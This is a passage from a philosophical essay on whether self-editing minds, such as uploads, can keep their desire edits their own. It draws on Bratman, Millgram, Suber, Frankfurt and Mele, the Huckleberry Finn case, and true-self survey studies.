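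Some critics doubt that governing oneself over time matters as much as Bratman thinks. Tenenbaum (2021), in *On self-governance over time*, accepts that self-governance at a moment can help explain the norms of rational planning, but doubts that self-governance over time can. Millgram suspects that many people don't have self-governance as an end. His examples are that they read romances and thrillers because they yearn to be swept away, and that they have children, which makes planning much harder. This objection may work against a theory of rationality for everyone, but it has less force against using the theory to check endorsement, because a mind that makes rules for editing itself presumably wants to govern itself.

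### Three edits to a policy about revenge

Suppose an upload named Oskar was cheated out of his savings by his business partner, Petra, before his scan. He still wants her to suffer, but for nearly as long as he has had this desire, his policy has been to give it no weight in his decisions. Now a firm considering Petra for a job asks him for a reference. He would love to ruin her chances, but under his policy that pleasure counts for nothing. The theft does count, because an employer needs to know about it. He plans to write a fair letter tomorrow.

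If Oskar deletes the desire overnight, almost nothing else changes. He wakes up without the wish to hurt Petra and writes the letter he had planned. His policy still covers any vengeful desires he may develop later. He does lose one link between his days, since a desire that lasts for years provides such a link, as Franklin's addict shows. But none of his plans depended on it. The deletion also differs from Ulysses's ropes, because Oskar writes the letter on his own judgement. A block that froze his hands whenever he typed something malicious would have been self-management. But his policy doesn't require the deletion. He can refuse to count a desire as a reason without getting rid of it, and he might think that anger is a fitting response to what Petra did.

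Deleting only the policy does more damage. The desire is as strong as before, and Oskar no longer has a settled view about whether it counts as a reason. He may remember that he meant to write a fair letter, but if he asks why he shouldn't enjoy hurting Petra, he has no ready answer. The edit cuts the link between this decision and the earlier ones that the policy shaped. It may also leave him less able to govern himself in the moment, unless another policy, such as honesty in references, takes its place.

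Now suppose he rewrites both, strengthening the desire and replacing the policy with one of giving it great weight. By breakfast he has no inner conflict, and he calmly writes a vicious letter. The letter fits his new standpoint, so he governs himself at that moment and would pass a structural test. But the edit has broken the ties between his earlier and later decisions about Petra. Yesterday he planned to write a fair letter and expected to still intend that today. This morning he is neither carrying out that plan nor revising it for a reason. He has less continuity than Sartre's young man, who at least kept the values behind both of his options. He is probably still the same person by Lockean standards, since his memories and most of his other plans are intact.

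Oskar might try to preserve the connection by planning the rewrite in advance. He would then have to decide from his existing standpoint, which gives the desire for revenge no weight, so he would need some other reason. Perhaps he thinks people cheat him because he is known to be harmless. This would connect the edit to a plan to protect himself and give him a reason to acquire a vengeful policy, but no reason to think that Petra's suffering counts in favour of anything. According to Millgram, Bratman excludes policies that people hold only because having them is expedient. After the rewrite, however, Oskar would hold the policy sincerely.

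Bratman's appeal to later regret wouldn't expose the problem either, because the edit removed the standpoint Oskar had yesterday, from which he would have regretted the letter.

A slower change could lead to the same policy and keep the ties. Suppose Oskar learns that Petra is cheating other people, and he decides that his anger can alert him to dangers he has been ignoring. A year later he concludes that wrongdoers ought to lose something, and that it isn't shameful to want this. Eventually he gives some weight to wanting Petra to suffer. At each step he revises one policy in light of others he still holds, and he can explain why. Millgram accepts that Bratman's theory allows this kind of change, and compares it to Otto Neurath's image of a ship that its crew rebuilds at sea, plank by plank, so that every plank may eventually be new.

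The number of days matters less than what happens in them. An upload that ran much faster than a biological brain might do several years of thinking in one night. Conversely, Oskar might set a timer to make one tiny, unexplained edit every night for three years. Each day's Oskar would closely resemble the previous day's, which would satisfy a Lockean theory that requires only a chain of overlapping similarities. It probably wouldn't satisfy Bratman, because Oskar wouldn't have settled on any of the changes himself.

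Bratman's kind of continuity is therefore harder to fake than Frankfurt's satisfaction or decisive commitment. Oskar could install calm or certainty in one night, but he could at most forge the memory of having made ten years of decisions under a policy.

### Millgram's professor

Millgram argues that people sometimes ought to break the ties, although Oskar's case makes doing so look like a mistake. He imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. The professor's policies include taking his old supervisor's advice, not basing life choices on outlandish rumours, and keeping politics out of career decisions. These policies suited an ordinary academic life, but now they all favour staying in Germany, when he should drop them immediately and leave.

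None of the professor's policies supports leaving, because he formed them without imagining anything like his present situation. Replacing them one at a time won't help if the policies he would use to judge each replacement are also mistaken. He might have had a general policy for emergencies, such as "stop, look and listen", but that is the right response to only some emergencies. On Bratman's account, it is hard to see how leaving could be fully the professor's own decision, though to Millgram it looks like an excellent example of someone thinking for himself.

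Millgram believes this problem is common in less terrible circumstances. People move through a series of specialised roles, each with its own policies, and boredom or frustration often prompts them to leave a role before they have a policy that justifies leaving. Franklin describes a man, Kevin, who is torn about how to spend his summer. In a moment of awakening, Kevin judges it best to devote the summer to his family, and he decides to do so. Franklin thinks the decision is Kevin's own even though, on Bratman's theory, Kevin didn't identify beforehand with the desire behind it.

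Bratman (2017) called Millgram's paper "a deep challenge" in a footnote to "Rational Planning Agency". According to Brent's (2018) review of *Rational and Social Agency*, Bratman had already replied in the collection where the paper appeared. He argued that a radical change counts as self-governed only if some stable, plan-like intention is at work in it, and that otherwise the professor who escapes has just been lucky. Brent thinks this leaves open the deeper question of whether a person is a connected set of mental states, as in Bratman's account, or a physical being that has those states and can survive discarding many of them.

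Bratman's reply has some force. The professor presumably intends to keep his family alive, and this intention connects his life before and after he leaves. But a connection this weak would also survive Oskar's overnight rewrite, since Oskar intended to go on living before it and still does. If that is enough, Bratman's condition rules out very few edits. If Bratman requires more, he may have to say that the professor didn't govern himself when he fled.

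Millgram suggests looking at how people respond to the world as well as at their internal organisation. The professor changes his policies because of what is happening around him, whereas nothing Oskar learned supports his overnight change. Millgram admits he has no worked-out theory of this responsiveness. Even so, his example is a good reason for an endorsement check not to reject every break in continuity. When there is a break, the mind should ask what the change is responding to.

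### Whether lasting values are good values

Continuity is good evidence that a policy belongs to someone, but much weaker evidence that the policy is good. Suppose Oskar's neighbour has kept up a feud for forty years, always giving revenge more weight than anything else. His decisions support one another, and he is satisfied with them. He has a strong claim to be governing himself, but this gives nobody else a reason to think that revenge deserves so much weight.

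In his essay on willpower, Bratman assesses what it is rational for people to do given what they already value. He says that whether those values correspond to important goods is a separate question.

The age of a policy can still give some reason to endorse it, as Ines's long experience with her values does, but only if the person is willing to notice when the policy turns out badly. Millgram observes that well-developed ideologies usually come with ways of dismissing the reasons against them. The neighbour's feud may have lasted because he treats every proposal to end it as an insult.

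Bratman also thinks the presumption in favour of an earlier policy holds only while the person doesn't distrust how they formed it. Suppose Oskar adopted his policy of ignoring vengeful desires after a course on forgiveness, and now discovers that Petra secretly paid for the course. The policy would still have organised years of his life, and he might decide to keep it, but he would have to re-examine the reasons he was given.

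## When the levels conflict and either one can be edited

Oskar lived for years with a desire for revenge and a policy of ignoring it. Most people with an inner conflict have to do something similar because they can't change either side of it quickly, but an upload could. Suppose Ines, an upload, badly craves a drink and has only a faint second-order desire to be rid of the craving. She can edit either desire.

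### Four things to do about a conflict

She could weaken or delete the craving, as she did in the easy case where she clearly sided with sobriety. She could change the second-order desire instead, so that she is content to be a drinker. She could leave both desires as they are and delete the guilt she feels after drinking. Or she could edit nothing and put up with the conflict.

Editing either desire would leave Ines wanting what she wants to want, so both edits would pass a structural test, although one would leave her sober and the other drunk.

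Deleting the guilt leaves the conflict in place. Ines would still crave drink and faintly prefer not to, so on Frankfurt's account she would remain an unwilling addict, though an untroubled one. Guilt is one of the ways people find out that they are acting against something they care about. Without it, Ines would have to notice the conflict by thinking about it, with less to prompt her to do so. If the guilt was all that kept her second-order desire alive, that desire might fade too.

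Putting up with the conflict takes effort and makes people somewhat unhappy, but it preserves both desires in case Ines later finds out that she sided with the wrong one.

### Editing favours the stronger desire

Suber argues that the power to edit desires makes a second-order desire easier to carry out, but no stronger. Suppose Ines only has to push a button to install code that would reduce her craving. If she wants the drink more than she wants to lose the craving, she won't push it. Suber calls this nearly a tautology, because there is no reason to expect people to do something while their contrary desires are stronger.

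Suber calls a mind "reform-minded" if its second-order desires are stronger than the first-order desires they conflict with, and "reform-averse" if they are weaker. A reform-minded mind will find the power to edit itself a blessing. A reform-averse mind may never use that power, or may use it to strengthen the first-order desire, or to remove the second-order desire if it still causes guilt or hesitation. Suber thinks a mind that edits itself in either of these ways becomes less free, because it has less to choose between and its deliberation has less effect. Whether a mind is reform-minded depends on roughly the same accidents as in humans.

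Suber asked whether outsiders may stop a mind from editing itself if they do so for its own good. Editing helps the stronger desire prevail, "of whichever order it might be". If it reliably helped second-order desires prevail, stopping it would leave the mind subject to desires it didn't want, which would be a strong reason not to interfere. Because it doesn't, Suber concluded that this argument doesn't settle the question.

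How much the claim about editing predicts depends on what "stronger" means. Suber uses "desire" broadly enough to cover values and standards, and he says that a machine desires something when its conflicting tendencies, on balance, favour it. On that reading, whatever a mind does is what it most desired, so the claim is almost impossible to dispute but predicts very little. If "stronger" means more intensely felt, the claim predicts more but has exceptions, because people sometimes act on a weakly felt conviction despite an intense craving. On either reading, a desire has no extra power over what happens just because it is about another desire.

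The endorsement check was supposed to make up for this. It depends only on whether Ines's endorsing attitudes favor a change, however faint those attitudes are. Under this rule she may delete her craving, but she may not delete her wish to be rid of it just because she would enjoy drinking more. But she also has to be motivated to follow the rule, and she most wants to skip the check on the evenings when she most wants to delete that wish.

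### A race between two edits

Desires get stronger and weaker during the day, so someone can want to reform at breakfast and no longer want to by nine in the evening. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters once edits are permanent.

Suppose Ines's second-order desire is the stronger one in a random 5% of hours, and she deletes her craving as soon as this happens. In the other 95%, the craving is stronger, but it is mainly a desire to drink and only indirectly a reason to edit anything, so in each of those hours she has only a 1% chance of deleting the second-order desire. Whichever edit she makes first is permanent and ends the conflict.

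In any given hour, then, she deletes the craving with probability 0.05 and the second-order desire with probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. If she does neither, the next hour begins in the same way. The probability that the craving is the one that eventually goes is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0095) ≈ 0.84.

Now suppose that guilt has begun to spoil her drinking, and the 1% chance rises to 10%. The probability becomes

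0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095) ≈ 0.34.

The two desires have equal prospects when the chance is a little over 5% per hour. The conflict also ends quickly, after about 17 hours on average in the first case and 7 in the second.

The first result suggests that Suber was too pessimistic in writing that self-rescue is hopeless when the second-order desire is weak, at least if strengths vary over time. Ines's second-order desire is weaker 95% of the time, but it still prevails in five cases out of six. This is because she acts on it immediately whenever she gets the chance, not because it represents how she feels for most of the week.

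When Ines gets the editing tool can matter as much as her readiness to use it. Suppose that the hours no longer come in random order, and that she has 95 hours of craving followed by five clear ones. If she gets the tool at the start of the craving, she faces a 1% risk in each of the 95 hours, and her chance of getting through them all is 0.99^95, or about 38%. If she gets it during the clear hours, the craving is certain to go.

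For a human drinker, a bad evening usually leads to only one evening of drinking, and a good morning to only a morning's sobriety, so the outcome depends on what she is like over months. If she could edit herself permanently, her state during a single hour could settle the outcome for good. This is also true of the 84%, although her friends would prefer that result.

### Changing the higher level to suit the lower

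The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a man, Chuck, who changed his higher-order attitudes to fit his desires without any special equipment. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) quotes the case. When Chuck was much younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but wasn't wholehearted about it. He freely set out to become wholehearted about this and about bullying vulnerable people, and he succeeded. Now he enjoys killing people, and he stalks and kills a homeless man.

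Chuck began with a taste for cruelty and some reservations about it, then got rid of the reservations. The cruelty now passes a structural test for being fully his own. Many people judge him morally responsible for the killing, as De Marco and Cyr note, though many judge differently when psychologists implant the same values in a kind woman overnight. De Marco and Cyr also report Michael McKenna's view that people who weren't manipulated can be responsible for the characters they act from, as well as for their actions. If that is right, Chuck is also responsible for having removed his reservations about cruelty.

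It is hard to say whether an endorsement check would have stopped him. His reservations about cruelty counted against the change, but he also wanted to lose them, and because that desire was about his own attitudes, it stood at least as high in the hierarchy as they did. A check that follows the highest desire would probably have let him go ahead. A check that requires unreserved approval would have blocked him, but it would also block Ines, because on some evenings she likes who she is after two glasses.

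### Bringing reactions into line with avowed values

Most people who want to resolve an inner conflict aren't like Chuck. In *Self-building technologies*, Kammerer (2020) imagines two people who want their reactions to match the values they already profess, and who get help from software that could exist now or soon.

Professor Truffle teaches philosophy and sincerely argues that all races are intellectually equal, but his spontaneous reactions are racist. White students' questions sound smarter to him even when they aren't, and a brilliant essay by a black student surprises him and makes him suspect plagiarism. He knows this, reads the research and attends the workshops. When he tries to compensate by being extra charitable to black students, he often patronises them. He then moves to teaching online and installs iDiversity, an application that removes names from the essays and emails he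 receives, replaces some of the wording that might reveal a student's ethnicity, and flags racially loaded content in what he is about to send.

Emma loves her husband, Charles, and they both value fidelity. But Charles is ugly, and she develops crushes on the handsome men she sees whenever she goes out. She then resents Charles, picks fights with him, and is angry with herself for being unfair. The happiest time she can remember was a fortnight in a Scottish village inhabited by a few old couples. Her augmented-reality glasses can run iFidelity, which slightly alters attractive faces so that they look plain. It alters each person's face in the same way every time, so she can still recognise people.

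Neither application edits the person who uses it. Truffle keeps his biased dispositions and Emma keeps her susceptibility to good looks, but they encounter fewer situations that trigger these traits. The conflict remains but comes up less often. This approach is also easy to undo. Emma can take off her glasses, so a decision made in a passing mood isn't permanent.

Kammerer argues that such tools would make their users more fully selves. He thinks being a self requires some psychological coherence, an ability to represent oneself accurately and directly, and some control over one's behaviour and thinking, though he allows that there may be other requirements. Truffle and Emma would become more coherent and have more control, because their unguarded behaviour would fit what they sincerely believe.

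However, Truffle could become just as coherent by giving up his belief in equality. He would then describe himself accurately and no longer have to struggle with his own reactions. Chuck is also very coherent. So something other than coherence must explain why Truffle's way of resolving his conflict is better. The obvious candidate is that his egalitarian belief is true and his reactions mislead him about who asked the better question. Whether that is so depends on facts about his students, not on which of his attitudes is higher-order.

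Emma's case is less clear because her attraction to strangers doesn't involve a mistake of this kind. She considers her resentment of Charles unfair. If she could edit herself, she might delete only the resentment, or she and Charles might reconsider monogamy. She values fidelity and the application serves that value, but a reader who values monogamy less may think she is working hard to suppress something harmless.

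Suber's argument has a similar gap. He says reform-averse minds make the harm from their first-order desires worse, but he explains in a note that he calls it harm because it is harmful by the standard of the second-order desire. If the second-order desire is mistaken, the reform-averse mind may be helping itself.

### Huckleberry Finn

The standard example of a mistaken higher-order attitude comes from Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) made it famous among philosophers. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience starts to trouble him. The only moral principles he has ever encountered treat slaves as property, so he believes he is robbing Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He decides to paddle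 ashore and report Jim.

On the way, Jim calls him the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick. Two men hunting for runaway slaves ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth, can't get the words out, and says Jim is white. He thinks he has acted weakly and wickedly.

Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons in this episode, the principles and arguments of his conscience, favor turning Jim in. Huck feels sympathy for Jim, but he has no argument for acting on it and doesn't tell himself that he also owes something to a friend. He just finds that he can't turn Jim in. If someone asked Huck for his values in a cool moment, as Watson recommends, he would probably give the principles that require turning Jim in.

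If Huck had been able to edit himself on the raft, he could have deleted his sympathy for Jim. The edit would have fit his principles, and he already regarded the sympathy as a weakness. It would have passed the endorsement check, and Jim would have gone back to slavery. Huck would probably have been at peace about it, because when he first decided to report Jim he "felt easy, and happy, and light as a feather".

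This doesn't mean feelings are generally a better guide than principles. Bennett's counterexample is a sick child who screams and clings to his mother when she tries to hand him to the doctor. Her sympathy makes her want to hold on to him, but she would be wrong to do so.

Bennett compares Huck with two men whose principles were terrible. One was Heinrich Himmler, who led the SS and commanded the Nazi concentration camps. He seems to have felt some sympathy and overridden it. He told his generals that the glorious thing was to carry out the killings while remaining "decent fellows", and he suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions that his physician attributed to inner division. Himmler presumably wanted to be rid of the nausea, but he disapproved of men who stopped feeling anything. He lived with the conflict and millions of people still died, so keeping a decent feeling does not guarantee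 that it will ever affect what someone does.

The other man is Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian who held that sinners deserve eternal torment. Edwards seems to have felt no conflict. He wrote that the saints in heaven will watch the damned suffer and rejoice, and that they will feel no pity because they will know that God has none. Bennett notes that this implies people can adjust their pity to fit an authority's dictates, and he suspects that ordinary sympathy played only a small part in Edwards's life. He considers Edwards's morality worse than Himmler's. Edwards thought that the blessed would have feelings to match their principles, and an upload could quickly edit its own feelings to do the same.

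Bennett thought people should let their sympathies and their principles correct each other. Principles can guide someone whose sympathies are weak, for example because they are angry or depressed. And when someone sees what a principle leads to and can't bear it, they have a reason to revise the principle. Deleting either the sympathies or the principles would end this mutual correction.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks more highly of Huck's sympathy. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she argues that Huck has come to see Jim as a fellow human being during their time together, although he couldn't put this into words. On this reading, he is responding to a good moral reason without knowing that it is one. If Arpaly is right, Huck's reluctance contains information that his principles leave out, and deleting the reluctance would lose that information.

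Philosophers disagree about how much credit Huck deserves. James Montmarquet argues that his act isn't praiseworthy, because Huck doesn't believe he ought to help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) replies that many of our everyday moral responses to other people don't depend on such beliefs. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, objects that a careful reading of the novel, especially its last part, doesn't support the lessons Bennett and Arpaly draw from it. But even if they misread the novel, a self-editing mind could face the conflict they see in Huck on the raft, and the edit would be a disaster for Jim however much credit Huck deserves.

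Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, give a reason to doubt one defence of the higher level, that Huck's principles, however bad, are at least his own. They propose that a belief or desire is a person's own, in one important sense, if it is stable, meaning that it would survive new experience, information and reflection. An alcoholic may sincerely want her desire to drink not to move her, yet that desire may still be a central part of who she is, one she could disown only disingenuously. Sayre-McCord and Smith grant that Frankfurt's hierarchy may capture what a person *willingly* owns. In their sense, though, Huck's affection for Jim may belong to him more than the principles he picked up in Missouri. That wouldn't make the affection wise, just as forty years of feuding didn't make Oskar's neighbour right about revenge.

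### Which level observers call the true self

Frankfurt's example of the unwilling addict seems to show that a person's second-order volition reflects who they really are. Readers easily agree that the man identifies with his desire to refrain, but they may agree because they think taking drugs is bad for him.

George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe tested this kind of judgement in three studies published in 2014. In the first study, 130 participants read short descriptions of people who had changed in morally good, morally bad or neutral ways, such as becoming an alcoholic, recovering from alcoholism or switching to another kind of computer. Participants said whether each change came from the person's "true self", the deepest and most essential part of them, or from a "surface self" that they had learned from others. They were more likely to attribute good changes to the true self. In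 the second study, with 201 participants, some changes fitted conservative values, such as an atheist becoming religious, and others fitted liberal values, such as a sexist coming to treat women as equals. Conservatives and liberals each tended to attribute the changes that suited their own politics to the true self.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. On a nine-point scale, participants gave good changes an average true-self rating of 6.81, neutral changes 5.74 and bad changes 5.23. The pattern didn't hold for every story. In the one about a boss, 233 participants attributed the bad change to the true self and 180 attributed the good one to it. The political result was much stronger than in the original study. Liberals rated the liberal changes 6.11 and the conservative ones 4.89, while conservatives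 rated the liberal changes 5.57 and the conservative ones 6.63.

The third study bears more directly on the authority of the higher level than these two, because it is about someone whose feelings and beliefs conflict rather than someone who changes. As Faraci and Shoemaker describe it in *Good Selves, True Selves*, some participants read about Mark, an evangelical Christian who believes homosexuality is wrong and coaches gay people in resisting their attractions, but who is himself attracted to men. Others read about a different Mark, a secular humanist who believes homosexuality is perfectly acceptable and coaches people in resisting their negative feelings about it, but who has such feelings himself. In both versions, he openly describes this as a personal struggle. Participants said which of Mark's attitudes belonged to his true self.

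| Mark's feelings and beliefs | Participants | Only the feelings | Both feelings and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attracted to men, believes it is wrong | Liberals | 57% | 30% |
| | Conservatives | 26% | 42% |
| Dislikes the thought of same-sex couples, believes they are acceptable | Liberals | 38% | 43% |
| | Conservatives | 68% | 20% |

Mark's reflective beliefs oppose his feelings in both versions. Liberals were about twice as likely as conservatives to say that only his attraction to men was his true self, and conservatives were nearly twice as likely as liberals to say this of his dislike of same-sex couples. If people identified the true self with what a person endorses, participants should have chosen his beliefs in both versions, regardless of their own politics.

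If we add the two columns, at least two thirds of each group counted Mark's feelings as part of his true self, even when they presumably disapproved of them. Participants' values seem to have affected mainly whether they also counted his beliefs, so the results don't quite show that people simply side with whichever level they think is good. Lee and Feldman didn't repeat this study, partly because attitudes towards religion in the United States are a sensitive subject and are changing fast. As a result, there is less evidence about conflicts between levels than about good and bad changes.

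Knobe (2024) states his conclusion from this line of research in his title, *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*. He asks readers to imagine Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self. In a second case, Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it, because her friends all use the drug and she wants to fit in. She rejects the aversion just as she rejected the craving, but people tend to regard the aversion as part of her true self.

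To separate reflection from goodness, Knobe adds a case in which neither option is better. Sandra, a student, is drawn to one subject and stays up at night reading about it, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that this is a mistake and that she should study another. According to Knobe, most people think her unreflective urge comes from her true self. He speculates that philosophers came to associate reflection with the true self because the urges people reject in real life are usually bad ones. If so, siding with the higher level might be a reasonable rule of thumb for someone who knows nothing else about a conflict, although it would have led Huck to the wrong choice.

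Faraci and Shoemaker doubt that people simply assume everyone is good deep down. They asked 307 participants about Tom, a proud racist who sees a black man fall in the street. In some versions, Tom's isolated community taught him racism. In others, he grew up learning to respect everyone and became a racist by choice. Tom either spits on the man or goes against his own moral beliefs and helps him up, rather as Huck does. Participants thought the spitting expressed Tom's true self less if he had learned his racism as a child, but a racist upbringing didn't reduce how much they thought the helping expressed it.

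Tom got the highest true-self ratings when he had chosen racism for himself and spat, well above his ratings when he had chosen racism for himself and helped. This is hard to explain on the theory that people see the true self as good. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt, so they look past a bad act when something outside the person, such as a deprived childhood, could explain it.

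Frankfurt could fairly reply that he was explaining what makes a desire someone's own, and that a survey can't refute his explanation. But he relied on his readers' reactions to the addict, and those reactions support his theory less if readers would have sided with the desire to refrain whether it was first-order or second-order.

The research also matters to anyone who wants advice about an edit. If Ines asks a friend which of her desires is really hers, his answer will probably depend partly on what he thinks of drinking. He may well be right about drinking, but then she would do better to ask him about that directly.

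## Edits that change the endorsing attitudes themselves

Huck's edit on the raft would have removed his sympathy for Jim and left his principles unchanged. An upload could also install a desire together with the attitude that approves of it. Oskar made this kind of edit overnight when he rewrote both his desire for revenge and his policy about it. Philosophers have argued about such changes for decades, but usually with examples in which someone else makes the change while the person is asleep.

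### Sweet Sally

The standard example is Mele's case of Sweet Sally, which De Marco and Cyr quote at length. Mele wrote it as a companion to the case of Chuck, who trained himself to be wholehearted about cruelty. Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on Earth, and her character leaves no room for even a desire to do anyone serious harm. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases the values that conflict with Chuck's and implants his, but leaves her memory intact. In the morning she wants to stalk and kill her neighbour George, whom she has always found unpleasant. The desire surprises her, so she thinks about it. She judges, correctly, that it fits her values, sees no good reason to hold back if she can get away with it, and kills George that afternoon.

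Sally passes a structural test at every step. She has a first-order desire to kill George, and on reflection she wants this desire to move her, which is the second-order volition that Frankfurt required in 1971. She is wholehearted, because the psychologists erased the values that would have opposed the killing. She has no interest in changing, so she is satisfied in Frankfurt's later sense. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes another of Frankfurt's requirements, that a person's attitudes be fairly well integrated with the rest of their mind. This would rule out a lone murderous urge in an otherwise kind woman, but Sally has all of Chuck's values along with the urge. She would also defend those values in a cool moment, which is Watson's test.

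Only her surprise suggests that anything is wrong, and no step of the test depends on it. The psychologists could have removed that too.

In the earlier notation, E is Sally's kind set of endorsing attitudes and E′ is the killer's set. A structural test on the morning of the murder uses E′, because those are the attitudes she has then, and she passes. The same test a day earlier would have used E, and she would have passed just as easily. If ownership is purely structural, each set has full authority while it lasts, and the theory doesn't rank one above the other. This is a problem for the endorsement check, which relies on prior endorsement and so uses E. Justifying that choice requires explaining why the earlier attitudes should have any authority over the later mind.

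### Frankfurt's hard line

Many readers feel that Sally isn't responsible for killing George. Frankfurt's theory implies that she is, and he accepted such implications. De Marco and Cyr call this a hard-line reply because it grants that the victim of manipulation is responsible.

Frankfurt had already taken this position in "Three Concepts of Free Action" (1975), where he imagined a devil or neurologist with complete control over someone's brain. If the controller causes each of the subject's thoughts and movements by a separate intervention, the subject is a puppet with no character of his own. But Frankfurt saw no compelling reason to deny that the subject acts freely if the controller gives him a stable character and then leaves it alone, or at least does not change it too often. The subject can then become responsible as anyone else does, by identifying with some of the desires he finds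 in himself.

Frankfurt gave his reasons more fully in a 2002 reply to Fischer, which Cyr (2018) quotes in *Carving a Life from Legacy*. He argued that everyone's character comes from "circumstances over which we have no control", and that these can change a person radically without making them any less responsible. He thought it didn't matter whether the causes are natural forces or another person's designs. Holding Sally responsible doesn't excuse the psychologists, however. Frankfurt had already allowed in 1971 that someone else might be morally responsible for the fact that a person has, or lacks, a free will.

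Cyr turns the first of these reasons into an argument. If people ever act freely, each of them must have a first free act. That act must come from a character they had no control over, since shaping their character would have required an earlier free act. So it must be possible to act freely from an unchosen character, and Sally may be doing so. Cyr grants that she has less control than an ordinary adult, much as a novice at tennis has less control over a serve than an expert does, but he thinks she has enough to act freely.

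Mele replied in *Moral responsibility and manipulation* (2020) that the argument fails. One difference between the two cases is that Sally had spent years building a character that ruled out the act, until the psychologists erased it, whereas a small child who acts freely for the first time has built no such character.

Frankfurt has other defenders. *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (2012) argues that his historically minded critics haven't discredited views like his. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* argues that how people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to whether they are responsible.

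The hard line implies that Oskar's vengeful policy is fully his from the moment the edit finishes, just as his old policy was the evening before. The only limit comes from Frankfurt's remark that the neurologist mustn't change the character too often. An upload that swapped characters every hour might begin to resemble the puppet, even though it would be making the changes itself. Frankfurt's remark gives history a small role, because a person's state at one moment doesn't show how often their character changes.

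### Three historical tests

The supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* entry explains the dispute with comparisons. Weight is a snapshot property because it doesn't depend on a thing's past. But a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, and a perfect copy of a dollar bill is still counterfeit. On a historical view, owning a desire is more like being a genuine dollar than like having a certain weight. The encyclopedia counts Bratman's theory as historical because it depends on ties to the past. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) instead groups him with Frankfurt as a structural theorist and puts Christman and Mele on the other side.

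In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr explain the general idea behind Mele's bypassing test. Sally got the attitudes behind her decision in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her own mental life, and Chuck didn't. People use these capacities when they weigh a new value against their old ones or work for years on a bad temper, but the psychologists gave Sally no chance to use hers.

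Mele's recent version is more specific. It says that a person isn't responsible for an action if four things are true:

1. For years, until the manipulation, the person's values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
2. The person was morally responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which the person did not consent and for which they are not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed the values and made the action attractive.
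4. Because of the transformation, either the person cannot bring themselves to do otherwise, or the only values that help them do otherwise are products of the manipulation and quite unlike the old ones.

Sally fits this description if she was responsible for her kindness, as Mele intends. The test describes only one way of losing responsibility and doesn't require people to have any particular kind of past. Mele keeps it narrow because he can't rule out beings like Athena, who is created by magic as an adult with beliefs and values and might be responsible for the first thing she does.

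John Christman proposed a different test in "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), based on how a desire formed. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention. The lack of resistance mustn't come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Oskar's policy of ignoring his vengeful desires could fail this test. He adopted it after a course on forgiveness, and he might have walked out if he had known that Petra was paying for the course.

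According to *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* (2000), Christman thought that any theory that requires people to "accept" the desires that move them leads to an infinite regress. His own test requires non-resistance, which is weaker than acceptance because someone can fail to resist a process without having any attitude towards it. In this respect, his test resembles Frankfurt's idea of satisfaction.

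John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza focus on what they call the mechanism behind an action, such as ordinary deliberation. The mechanism has to respond to reasons, and the person has to have made it their own by "taking responsibility" for it. As Mele reports, taking responsibility requires people to see themselves as agents whose choices affect the world, to see themselves as fair targets for reactions such as resentment and gratitude, and to base both beliefs appropriately on their evidence. Children get much of this evidence when they break things and see how others react.

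It is hard to say whether Sally passes. If the mechanism is just deliberation, she took responsibility for it as a child and the psychologists left it intact. If it includes the values she deliberates with, it is new and she has not had time to take responsibility for it.

Mele doubts that the requirement about evidence is needed. He imagines Phil, a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight without drawing on any of his past experience. The next morning Phil helps build a house for charity, as he often does, and for once thinks he deserves some credit. His new view of himself isn't based on evidence in the way the requirement demands, but few readers will deny that he is responsible for his good deed.

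### Original design and sudden storms

All three tests are designed for people who already have a character when the manipulators arrive. In another of Mele's stories, which De Marco and Cyr also quote, the goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the state of the universe and its laws to create a zygote that will grow into Ernie, a man whose actions will bring the event about. Many people think Ernie isn't responsible either. But Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass. He grew up in the usual way, went through nothing he would have resisted had he paid closer attention, and learned from ordinary evidence that people held him to account.

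Someone who favours a historical test can accept that Ernie is responsible, since his life is like anyone else's apart from Diana's plan. It is harder to accept that a mind that starts out as an adult is responsible. Mele describes "minutelings", cloned bodies that scientists keep unconscious until they add a complete psychological profile with false memories of a normal life. Each lives for at most a minute, and Mele says he doesn't know whether a minuteling is responsible for what it decides. An engineer might likewise write a profile from scratch and run it as an emulation. A bypassing test gives no grounds for objecting to this, because there was no earlier mind to bypass.

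This creates a loophole for anyone who wants to edit a mind. Some philosophers doubt that the woman who wakes up in Sally's bed is still Sally, though others have argued that she is. If the doubters are right, the killer is a new person who had no earlier capacities to bypass, so she passes the historical test. A larger edit would then pass where a smaller one fails. To close the loophole, a historical test would also have to cover what the edit did to the original mind.

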